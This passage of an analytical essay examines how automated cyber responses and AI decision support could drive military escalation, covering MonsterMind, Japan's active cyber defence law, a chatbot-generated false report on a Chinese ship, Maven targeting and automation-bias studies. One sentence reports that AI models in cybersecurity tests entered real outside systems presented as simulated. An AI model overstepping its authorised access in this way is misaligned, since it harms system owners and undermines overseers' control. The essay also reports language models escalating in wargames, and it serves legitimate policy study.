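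Effects can also spread beyond the target. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) points out that an attack on one organisation can reach thousands because many computers share the same weaknesses. One of its examples is NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017 and that crippled companies around the world. Even a tool that does not spread can cause wide damage if it hits a machine many people depend on. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), said the agency tried to hack into a major Syrian internet router in 2012 and disabled it by mistake. This temporarily crippled internet access in Syria, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*.

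When someone enters a computer without permission, its owner must guess why. An intruder who maps a network may want to steal from it or to sabotage it later, and the early steps can look identical. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) lists this confusion as one way a nuclear-armed state might wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. A tool that entered a military server only to trace a hacker could give that impression.

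Software may even be wrong about whether its target is real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic assessment report that the company's AI models, during tests, entered real outside systems that their instructions had presented as simulated.

### A response that hits a hospital

Consider a hypothetical attack on a power company in country A, which has software authorised to strike back:

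- **02:00:00.** The software detects commands from outside that are switching off substations. It blocks them and isolates three machines.
- **02:00:05.** It traces the commands to a server in country B, which is neutral.
- **02:00:09.** It disables the server by erasing the files the server needs to start.

The server belongs to a hospital, which uses it for laboratory results. The attackers had hijacked it weeks earlier. Without the results, the hospital diverts ambulances, and a patient dies on the way to another hospital. The attackers switch to a different server within twenty minutes.

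The software correctly traced the commands to that server, so better tracing would not have prevented the death. The software also needed information about what else the server did, and that information was inside the hospital.

The earlier rule for firing a missile can be adapted to this case. Suppose disabling the server prevents 1 unit of damage beyond what blocking has already prevented. Suppose also that disabling a server on which lives or a country's defences depend costs 205 units, the figure used earlier for a wrongful shot with a 2% chance of starting a war. If a share *h* of hijacked servers are of this kind, striking back is worthwhile on average only if

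205 × *h* < 1, or *h* < 0.5%.

If blocking were impossible and the attack would otherwise do 10 units of damage, the limit would rise to 10/205, or about 5%. In this example, having a safe alternative makes the standard for striking back ten times stricter. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the smaller harm to other innocent owners. Nobody knows the true value of *h*, and attackers have a reason to raise it by hijacking machines that defenders would be reluctant to hit.

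Now suppose the server belongs to a company that keeps maintenance records for a nuclear power's early-warning radars. The only damage is a few hours of lost records. But the nuclear power's technicians find destructive code from country A in a network connected with its nuclear forces, and they cannot immediately tell whether the same code is in the radars. In peacetime they would probably have days to check, but during a crisis their leaders might fear that an attack on the radars had begun, particularly if the radars also served conventional forces. If they called country A for an explanation at 02:15, the official who answered might not know that the software had done anything.

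### MonsterMind

The best-known example of automatic cyber retaliation is MonsterMind, an NSA project that may never have existed in working form. James Bamford described it in Wired in August 2014, based on interviews with Edward Snowden in Moscow. Snowden said it would automatically hunt for the beginnings of foreign cyberattacks and could fire back without human involvement. He worried that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the United States would then end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

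The evidence is very thin. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the programme was "in the works", attributed the account to the interviews, and said the NSA had declined to comment on the specifics. SecurityWeek carried a report that attributed the account to a leaked document, but said only that Wired had reviewed some of the leaked documents. Neither account describes a design, a test or an actual counterattack. "Firing back" could have meant anything from dropping hostile traffic at the border to damaging foreign computers, and only the latter would clearly have been an attack on another country.

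MonsterMind therefore shows, at most, that someone in the American government worked on automatic retaliation. Snowden's hospital example is still a good objection to any such system, because it requires only that attackers can disguise their location.

### The American delegation of 2018

The United States has openly delegated some authority over cyber operations, though to people rather than to automated systems. In August 2018 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The Congressional Research Service, citing the Pentagon, says he gave the secretary of defense more authority that year over certain military cyber operations. In practice this let the Pentagon and US Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*.

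This delegation is formal, not de facto, so a named official holds the authority and answers for its use. But it also moves the decision away from the White House, where officials are more likely to know about a secret negotiation that an operation might wreck. General Grechko lacked such knowledge when he ordered the shot at the U-2.

The Biden administration began a review of the memorandum, which remained in force. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the second Trump administration would also re-examine it, citing people familiar with the plans. The memorandum was still classified then. It is not publicly clear whether officials have since changed it, and whether or how it addresses automation.

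A newer memorandum, signed on 12 August 2026, allows private companies to carry out operations against foreign criminal groups. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) says that the companies act under the government's "direction, control, and authority". The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) says that officials must review every operation and approve it in writing. A company must also warn the government if it comes to believe that an operation may cause deaths or an event comparable to an armed attack, which is a sensible attempt to identify a strategic decision before it happens.

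Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* that the programme excludes hackers directed by states. This limit depends on identifying attackers correctly, and a criminal gang may also be working for an intelligence service. The memorandum's definition of surveillance, as Wiley quotes it, also covers "temporary disruption" that is not meant to cause physical effects or make a system less usable. The foreign owner of a disrupted server may see little difference between such disruption and an attack.

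### Japan's approval procedure

Japan set out a procedure in public law when its parliament passed active cyber defence legislation on 16 May 2025, as *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* recounts. Among other things, the legislation lets the authorities monitor some communications data for threats, and enter and neutralise the computers behind an attack. Parliament gave the government time to prepare, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* projected that the neutralisation powers would be operational within a year and a half, by late 2026.

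The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* sets out when Japanese police may enter a compromised system, identify malicious software and neutralise it. Qualified officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency may do so if they detect a suspected attack and must act immediately to prevent serious harm. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, which Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025) calls the Cyber Communications Oversight Committee. If the computer is abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister first. The armed forces gain powers to protect their own systems and certain systems of the American forces in Japan, according to Dark Reading.

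Consulting the foreign minister is the most useful of these checks on escalation. Committee members can judge whether an intrusion is lawful and necessary, but the foreign ministry is more likely to know that the server's host country is in a dispute with a third power.

In an emergency, officers may act without the committee's approval and notify it afterwards. A law on cyber defence could hardly work without this exception, but it may cover a large share of cases. If the committee needs two hours to decide, any attack that would do serious damage within two hours is an emergency, and many attacks would. The officers on duty would usually judge how urgent the attack is, much as a ship's captain judges whether an approaching aircraft justifies self-defence. The law gives the power to designated officers, so there is at least a person to hold responsible. But if those officers came to rely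 on a tool that found and disabled servers in seconds, the only decision left to them could be whether to switch it on.

### Cyberattacks have seldom led to armed retaliation

The record so far is fairly reassuring. Healey and Singh conclude that conflict within cyberspace has steadily intensified but has not yet escalated beyond it. In 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

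Scholars offer several explanations for this restraint. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that cyber operations rarely do enough damage to make an armed response attractive. Many of the effects of cyber operations are also reversible, and secrecy lets a victim ignore an attack without looking weak. Leaders can also use a cyber operation in place of more destructive action, as the United States did in 2019 when it answered Iran's downing of a drone with cyberattacks instead of an air strike.

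Experiments point the same way. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, two American political scientists, gave almost 1,100 US citizens a description of an attack on critical American infrastructure. They varied whether the attack came by computer, by air or with nuclear weapons, and how much harm it did, so that they could compare reactions to the same harm done by different means. As they reported in Good Authority, support for answering with air strikes when the attack had killed thousands was:

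| Means of attack | Support for air strikes in response |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

*Responding to Uncertainty* cites a fuller 2019 study by Kreps and Schneider for the same finding. The gap of 13 percentage points between the first two rows is good evidence that people treat the means of attack as a threshold in itself, but 42% is still a substantial share. The researchers also suggest that respondents may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, because none had yet happened. An actual attack of that kind might change their minds.

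The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a similar exercise with 800 people. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred offensive escalation. In an accompanying wargame, players standing in for leaders in Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found a less patient public. Americans in their experiment supported retaliation in kind, and were more willing to escalate as the damage and deaths increased. Together, these surveys suggest that a government whose citizens had died in a cyberattack would have some room to hold back, though less as the death toll rose. They don't show what a cabinet would do, since most respondents were members of the public with no secret intelligence and no responsibility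 for the result.

### Would restraint survive automatic responses?

Some of the restraint in the historical record would probably persist if responses were automated, because victims showed most of it. If country A's software disables a hospital server in country B, A's leaders have lost control of that response, but B's leaders can still decide what to do next. B would most likely protest, expel some diplomats and demand compensation.

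The record says less about the targets that automatic software might hit. People chose the targets of most past operations, and they presumably avoided many that looked too dangerous. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), the command's work ranges from defensive searches of allied networks to support for military operations in Iran and Venezuela. Suppose planners reject the most dangerous 1% of possible targets. Then 8,000 missions without a war reveal nothing about that 1%, while software that lacked the planners' knowledge might hit about 80 such targets in 8,000 responses. (The 1% is illustrative.)

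Automation could also make each response provoke a larger one. Healey and Singh borrow the idea of gain from control theory, the engineering of systems that react to their own effects. If each response is half as large as the act that provoked it, the gain is 0.5, and an initial attack of 10 units leads to a total of 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., or 20 units. At a gain of 0.9, the total is 100. At 1 or above, the exchange does not die out on its own. People can lower the gain at any point by choosing not to respond, but software stops only if someone has written a rule for when it should. The danger is greater if the other side's responses are automatic too.

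Healey and Singh also warn about lag, the time between an event and a visible reaction to it. A long lag makes it hard for either side to tell which act provoked which response. Automation can shorten the lag, but it speeds up the response much more than the attribution, so a government could strike back within seconds and learn weeks later that it had blamed the wrong party.

Most of the evidence for restraint also comes from periods of relative calm between the major powers. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can release pressure in such periods but become destabilising in an acute crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* adds that nobody has experience of using them in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and finds nothing in the research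 to justify confidence that they would be safe. Governments may also be less inclined to confine their responses to computer networks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the American strategy of March 2026 states that responses will not be limited to the "cyber realm".

A government whose software hit the wrong country would have to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. To prove this, it might have to reveal how a secret system worked and which weaknesses it exploited, and its cyber agency would resist that. The other government might not believe the explanation anyway. When the United States shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran called it a deliberate crime, although the Americans said it was a mistake and published much of their investigation.

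## How does AI that only advises come to shape the decision to use force?

A decision support system analyses, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. A government therefore cannot truthfully say that nobody ordered the resulting attack, as it could if its cyber software hit the wrong country. The official chain of command is unchanged, but a commander who approves a strike rarely sees the raw intelligence behind it. The commander sees only what software and staff have produced from that intelligence, and many of the errors happen at that earlier stage.

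### From raw intelligence to a recommendation

Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 items a day, including intercepted messages, satellite images and shipping records, and nobody has time to read them all. Software picks the 50 that look most relevant. If the item showing that a barracks has become a clinic is ranked 51st, or sits in a database that the software cannot search, the commander has no reason to ask about it.

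The software then summarises what it has selected, and the summary can leave out doubts. An intercept might support the sentence "the crates may contain machine parts with a possible nuclear use". A summary might reduce this to "the crates contain nuclear components", which is easier to act on and possibly false. The software may also rank the available responses, using a score that somebody designed earlier, perhaps for another purpose. Staff who receive a finished recommendation every two minutes will also feel pressure to decide at that pace, even if events do not require it.

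Human staff officers also select, simplify and rank information, and they too can hurry their commanders. But an officer can usually explain where a claim came from, and a commander who has worked with that officer for a year knows how far to trust the explanation. A chatbot may generate an explanation that doesn't reflect where its claim came from.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how such a summary nearly led to an armed boarding in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran.

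An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst's exact question is not public, and CNN could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

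The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and learned that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's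 *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

It is not publicly clear what made the officials look again. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's account does not explain how they found the error or exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. It is also unclear who ordered the preparations and whether President Trump knew about them.

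The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to the AFP news agency, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026).

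The public evidence for the incident therefore comes from four unnamed people. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", though the second claim is that person's opinion of what might have followed. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, so the claim that the report was false also rests on these sources. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, requested investigations by inspectors general, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). But they too were relying on press reports. The outline of the story is probably right, since several sources described overlapping parts of it.

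Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, better than it fits the commanders, because officials apparently did not know that AI was involved until they investigated. The commanders trusted an official report, as they ordinarily must, and its format hid the use of AI, which was a reason to be more careful.

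Lack of time is also a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so someone could probably have called the analyst before any aircraft took off.

### How missing doubt changes the best option

A commander who has the facts slightly wrong may still choose well. A commander who is unaware of the doubt about those facts can easily choose badly, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that stopping real nuclear components is worth 100 units, and that there are three ways to try:

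- Boarding the ship at sea has a 90% chance of stopping the components. It causes 5 units of diplomatic damage if the report is right, and 80 if it is wrong.
- Following the ship and arranging an inspection in port has a 70% chance, and costs 2 units either way.
- Asking the Chinese government to intervene has a 40% chance, and costs nothing.

If *p* is the probability that the report is right, boarding is worth 90*p* − 5*p* − 80(1 − *p*) on average, or 165*p* − 80. The inspection is worth 70*p* − 2, and asking is worth 40*p*. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

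| Option | Value if the report is certain | Value if it is 50% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Board at sea | 85 | 2.5 |
| Inspect in port | 68 | 33 |
| Ask Beijing | 40 | 20 |

Boarding is the best option only if *p* is above about 0.82. Software that treated the report as certain would rank boarding first, and its arithmetic would be correct. A commander could check every line of the ranking without finding the mistake, because it is in a sentence someone wrote days earlier.

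The same calculation shows why including cautious options helps. If the software had offered only different ways of boarding the ship, restoring the doubt would not have changed the recommendation much.

### A thousand targets in a day

Even when every report is accurate, advice can also shape a war by increasing the number of strikes that are possible. If software helps a staff find and prepare far more targets, commanders may approve each one on its merits while nobody makes the strategic decision about how intense the campaign should be.

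Suppose 50 analysts work 12-hour shifts, and each needs four hours to prepare a target. Together they produce 150 targets a day. If software cuts the preparation time to half an hour, they produce 1,200. If commanders approve every sound target and have enough weapons, the campaign becomes eight times as intense because analysts prepare targets faster. Their slower pace had limited the campaign, though no one had intended it to.

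The chance of an unexpected reaction also grows with the number of strikes. If each strike carries an independent 0.1% chance of crossing one of the opponent's thresholds, the chance of crossing at least one is about 14% after 150 strikes (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰) and about 70% after 1,200. Real strikes are not independent, and some targets are far more sensitive than others. But an officer who approves strikes one at a time sees a 0.1% risk each time and may never see the cumulative risk.

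The opening of the Iran war in late February 2026 is the main example of AI-assisted targeting on this scale. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff select targets. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier press reports summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that American forces struck 1,000 targets that day in a barrage that Maven enabled. If both figures are right, the forces hit about as many targets as the system suggested, though not necessarily the same ones. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the total for the first days at more than 3,000.

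The high volume of strikes in Iran was probably a political choice that Maven made easier to carry out. These numbers do not show that the software made the war more intense than American leaders wanted. Those leaders had chosen to attack, and air forces have long tried to open a campaign with as many strikes as possible, before the enemy can hide or disperse. The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 flew well over a thousand sorties on the first day of its main air assault, without a language model.

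The danger is greater in a limited campaign. A president might approve strikes on a rival's missile launchers, expecting about 20 a day as a warning. Software then finds 200 launchers. Each is a lawful target within the president's order, and a commander approves every one. The rival takes the strikes as an attempt to disarm it and responds accordingly. To prevent this, the president would have to limit the number of targets as well as the type.

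### What AI contributed to the Minab school strike

One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Keating. American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The senators' letter mentions reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data, and many people have since described Minab as an AI failure.

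The Los Angeles Times found an older problem, as The Decoder recounts. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

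| Failure | Did it require AI? |
|---|---|
| The analyst's 2019 note sat in an unlinked system | No |
| Several reviews left the old entry in place | No |
| The imagery was seven years old | No |
| Commanders had to check about 1,000 targets for one day | Partly, since Maven made the volume easier to reach |
| Nobody caught the error before the strike | Unknown |

The last row is uncertain because American doctrine does not require target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme behind the system, said a command had no excuse for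 failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism.

It is not established that Maven recommended the school. Even if it did, a human planner using the same database would also have seen a naval facility. AI most likely contributed by increasing the number of targets. Suppose 1% of the entries in a database are dangerously out of date and the software adds no errors of its own. A staff that strikes 150 targets from the database will make one or two mistakes, and a staff that strikes 1,200 will make about 12.

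Better use of AI might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Keating. This should help when the software can access the newer information, but in 2019 it could not have accessed the analyst's note.

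The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that early in the Gaza war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the output of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected Hamas members, even though it was wrong in up to 10% of cases. The report relied on unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputed it, describing Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check information. If the officers were right, human approval did little to reduce errors, because a reviewer who accepts every name also accepts the wrong ones.

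### Governments made the same mistakes without AI

In 1993 American intelligence concluded that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships followed it for weeks. Saudi officials, with American advisers, inspected it in port and found no such chemicals. China demanded an apology and the United States refused, but the two countries did not fight.

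Minab also has a precedent in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when an American bomber killed three people during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The CIA had meant to nominate a nearby Yugoslav arms agency as the target. It had located the building by a faulty method, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. Crowds in China attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts. President Clinton apologised, and the crisis passed without a military response.

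These cases are good evidence that false intelligence and stale databases can occur without AI. They also suggest that boarding the Chinese ship in 2026 would more likely have caused a severe diplomatic crisis than a war, although an armed boarding during a nearby war is much more provocative than an inspection in a Saudi port.

"Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs wargaming research at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating. But she thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

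The main differences seem to be speed and polish. An analyst with a weak case for nuclear cargo would once have had to write several pages defending it, and might have noticed the gaps while writing. A poorly argued draft would also have made readers suspicious. A chatbot can write fluent prose for a weak case as well as a strong one. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Nobody has published a count, so it is impossible to say whether AI has made false reports more common or has only changed how people produce them.

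### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and half the students also had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to mention a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working alone. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

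The same researchers and a colleague later tested whether a second person would help. Pairs made both kinds of error about as often as individuals did, which suggests that just adding a second approver may not prevent them. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no more likely to notice problems that the computer had missed.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers varied how thoroughly they said the AI system had been tested. They measured the advice's influence by comparing participants' first and second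 answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-trust the advice, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People were also more likely to change their answers when the task was hard or when the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested more extreme choices. In two experiments, participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified one of them from memory, and decided whether to fire a simulated drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, according to the University of California, Merced,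 where the team worked.

Most of these participants were members of the public or students, with no training in targeting and no real lives at stake. Those in the drone experiment also saw the images so briefly that they could reasonably doubt their own memory. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people defer to machines under uncertainty than of how often a trained officer would do so. An analyst who is right 80% of the time alone should usually defer to a system that is right 95% of the time. But deferring is harmful in the rare case where independent evidence contradicts the system, or where an error could mean a confrontation with China.

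Horowitz and Kahn's results give some reason to expect over-trust to shrink as soldiers and analysts learn more about AI, but it could grow in the short run. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Many of them will know a little about AI, and Horowitz and Kahn found the most bias among people with that level of knowledge.

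Professional experience may protect people less than experience with AI does. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every experienced airline pilot who received a false message that an engine was on fire shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it running normally.

People also learn from experience only about cases in which they find out the answer. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot 200 routine shipping questions and can confirm that 190 of the answers were right. The analyst will reasonably conclude that the chatbot is about 95% reliable. If it is right only half the time about nuclear cargo, those 200 answers would not show it. Intelligence analysts often never learn whether a report was correct, and the public still does not know what the Chinese ship was carrying.

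## Does automation make escalation more likely?

An analyst who trusts a chatbot too much can help start a confrontation, but analysts made similar mistakes before chatbots existed. To show that automation makes escalation more likely, one has to find crises in which a machine contributed and then ask whether people doing the same work would have done better.

Warnings about automation usually combine four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

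- Speed: automated systems act before anyone can reconsider.
- Misreading: machines fail to recognise signals of restraint, such as an aircraft turning away or a strike that deliberately spares an important target.
- Interaction: opposing systems react to each other, and the exchange grows in a way that neither side intended.
- Exposure: leaders take more risks when no crew of their own can be killed.

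These effects can also work against each other. A leader may send an uncrewed aircraft somewhere too dangerous for a pilot, and then find its loss easier to forgive.

### Speed and the time to reconsider

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports an often-cited wargame in which the United States and its allies confronted China in a future East Asia where AI and autonomous systems were widely used. Players chose how much autonomy to give their forces and used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

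Handing control to a machine to show resolve is an example of what Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance." In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, cites survey experiments suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. Some governments may therefore want a fast system partly because the danger it creates makes their threats more credible.

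RAND calls the study exploratory. One game can show that informed people might choose such settings and be surprised by the result, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen. Even if automated forces caused inadvertent escalation in only one game in 20, there would be a 5% chance of seeing it in the first game. RAND also didn't run a parallel game in which the same players faced the same crisis with slower, crewed forces, so it's unclear how much automation contributed to the escalation.

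A later experiment, described in *Algorithmic Stability* from the Washington think tank CSIS, did have a comparison group. It used crisis games held in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led a fictional nuclear power whose ally was under threat from a rival. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that it had done so to some degree. The rival's moves followed a script that took both groups up the escalation ladder.

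The two groups handled the early crisis in much the same way, combining diplomacy with economic and military pressure, and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. Some players tried to slow events down to make time for diplomacy. In the last round, after widespread conventional attacks, players who did not know the extent of the rival's AI chose stronger conventional strikes than those who did.

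The games are not enough to support CSIS's conclusion that AI does not pose risks "on its own". The rival had AI in both groups, so the experiment tested the effect of uncertainty about AI, not of its presence. With only about 15 players in each group, it would also more likely than not fail to detect a true gap of 30 percentage points in how often the groups chose an option. The one statistically significant difference is weak evidence because CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

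Speed can also give leaders more time. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that software might detect a missile launch sooner and leave more time for deliberation. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and staff need six minutes to confirm the launch, which leaves the leader four. If software cuts the confirmation to one minute, the leader has nine. (The figures are illustrative.)

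The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the speed hypothesis. Risk rises when automation shortens the time between classifying a target and doing something irreversible. In 2003, for example, a Patriot launcher fired after an officer gave an order intended only as preparation. Faster sensing should reduce the risk, unless commanders use the minutes they save to act sooner.

### Could opposing systems start a flash war?

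The idea of a "flash war" comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell about 9% from the previous day's close, with much of the drop coming within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

The staffs of the two American market regulators traced the crash partly to one large order. At 2.32 that afternoon, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only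 about 200.

The selling program was designed to sell more when trading volume rose, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If the same traders passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, it would aim to sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had appeared.

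At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. But some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the crash's definitive cause is still unknown, and that technical glitches and the way trading was spread across several markets made it worse. It sees a parallel with military AI, where individually reasonable responses can also combine into a disaster. For example, one side's drones might move closer to watch a rival's ships. The ships' software might then activate their targeting radars, which the drones would classify as preparation for an attack.

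The market analogy is weakest on how such an episode would end. No third party has the authority to pause two rival armed forces for five seconds, as an exchange can pause everyone who trades on it. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship the way the exchanges could cancel trades. Losses in battle also give the losing side a reason to hit back, whereas falling prices attract bargain hunters, who help to stop the fall.

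In other ways, armed forces are less prone to runaway reactions than markets. A trading program can place thousands of orders at almost no cost, but a warship carries a limited number of missiles, and each takes time to reach its target. Rival ships and aircraft also spend most of their time too far apart to trigger each other's automated systems. A flash war is easier to imagine between computer networks or drone swarms, where each action uses few resources and the two sides may be in constant contact.

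One side can also stop the escalation by itself. A full round of action and reaction multiplies the violence by the product of the two sides' gains. If both gains are 1.2, the product is 1.44 and the exchange keeps growing. If one side cuts its gain to 0.6 while the other stays at 1.2, the product falls to 0.72 and the exchange dies out. However, the restrained side sometimes answers an attack with less force than it received, which its commanders may find hard to accept.

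No publicly documented case exists of two states' automated weapons escalating a conflict by reacting to each other. A 2023 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, warns that accidental or inadvertent escalation becomes more likely without a framework for assessing how different nations' autonomous weapons would interact. Such a framework would be hard to build because each side keeps its software secret and can test its own only against guesses about the other's. Escalation through these interactions is plausible where systems can act easily and repeatedly, but the evidence for it comes from markets and simulations.

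### Language models in simulated crises

Language models let researchers watch machines react to each other over many rounds. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with human feedback, according to a brief on the experiment from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

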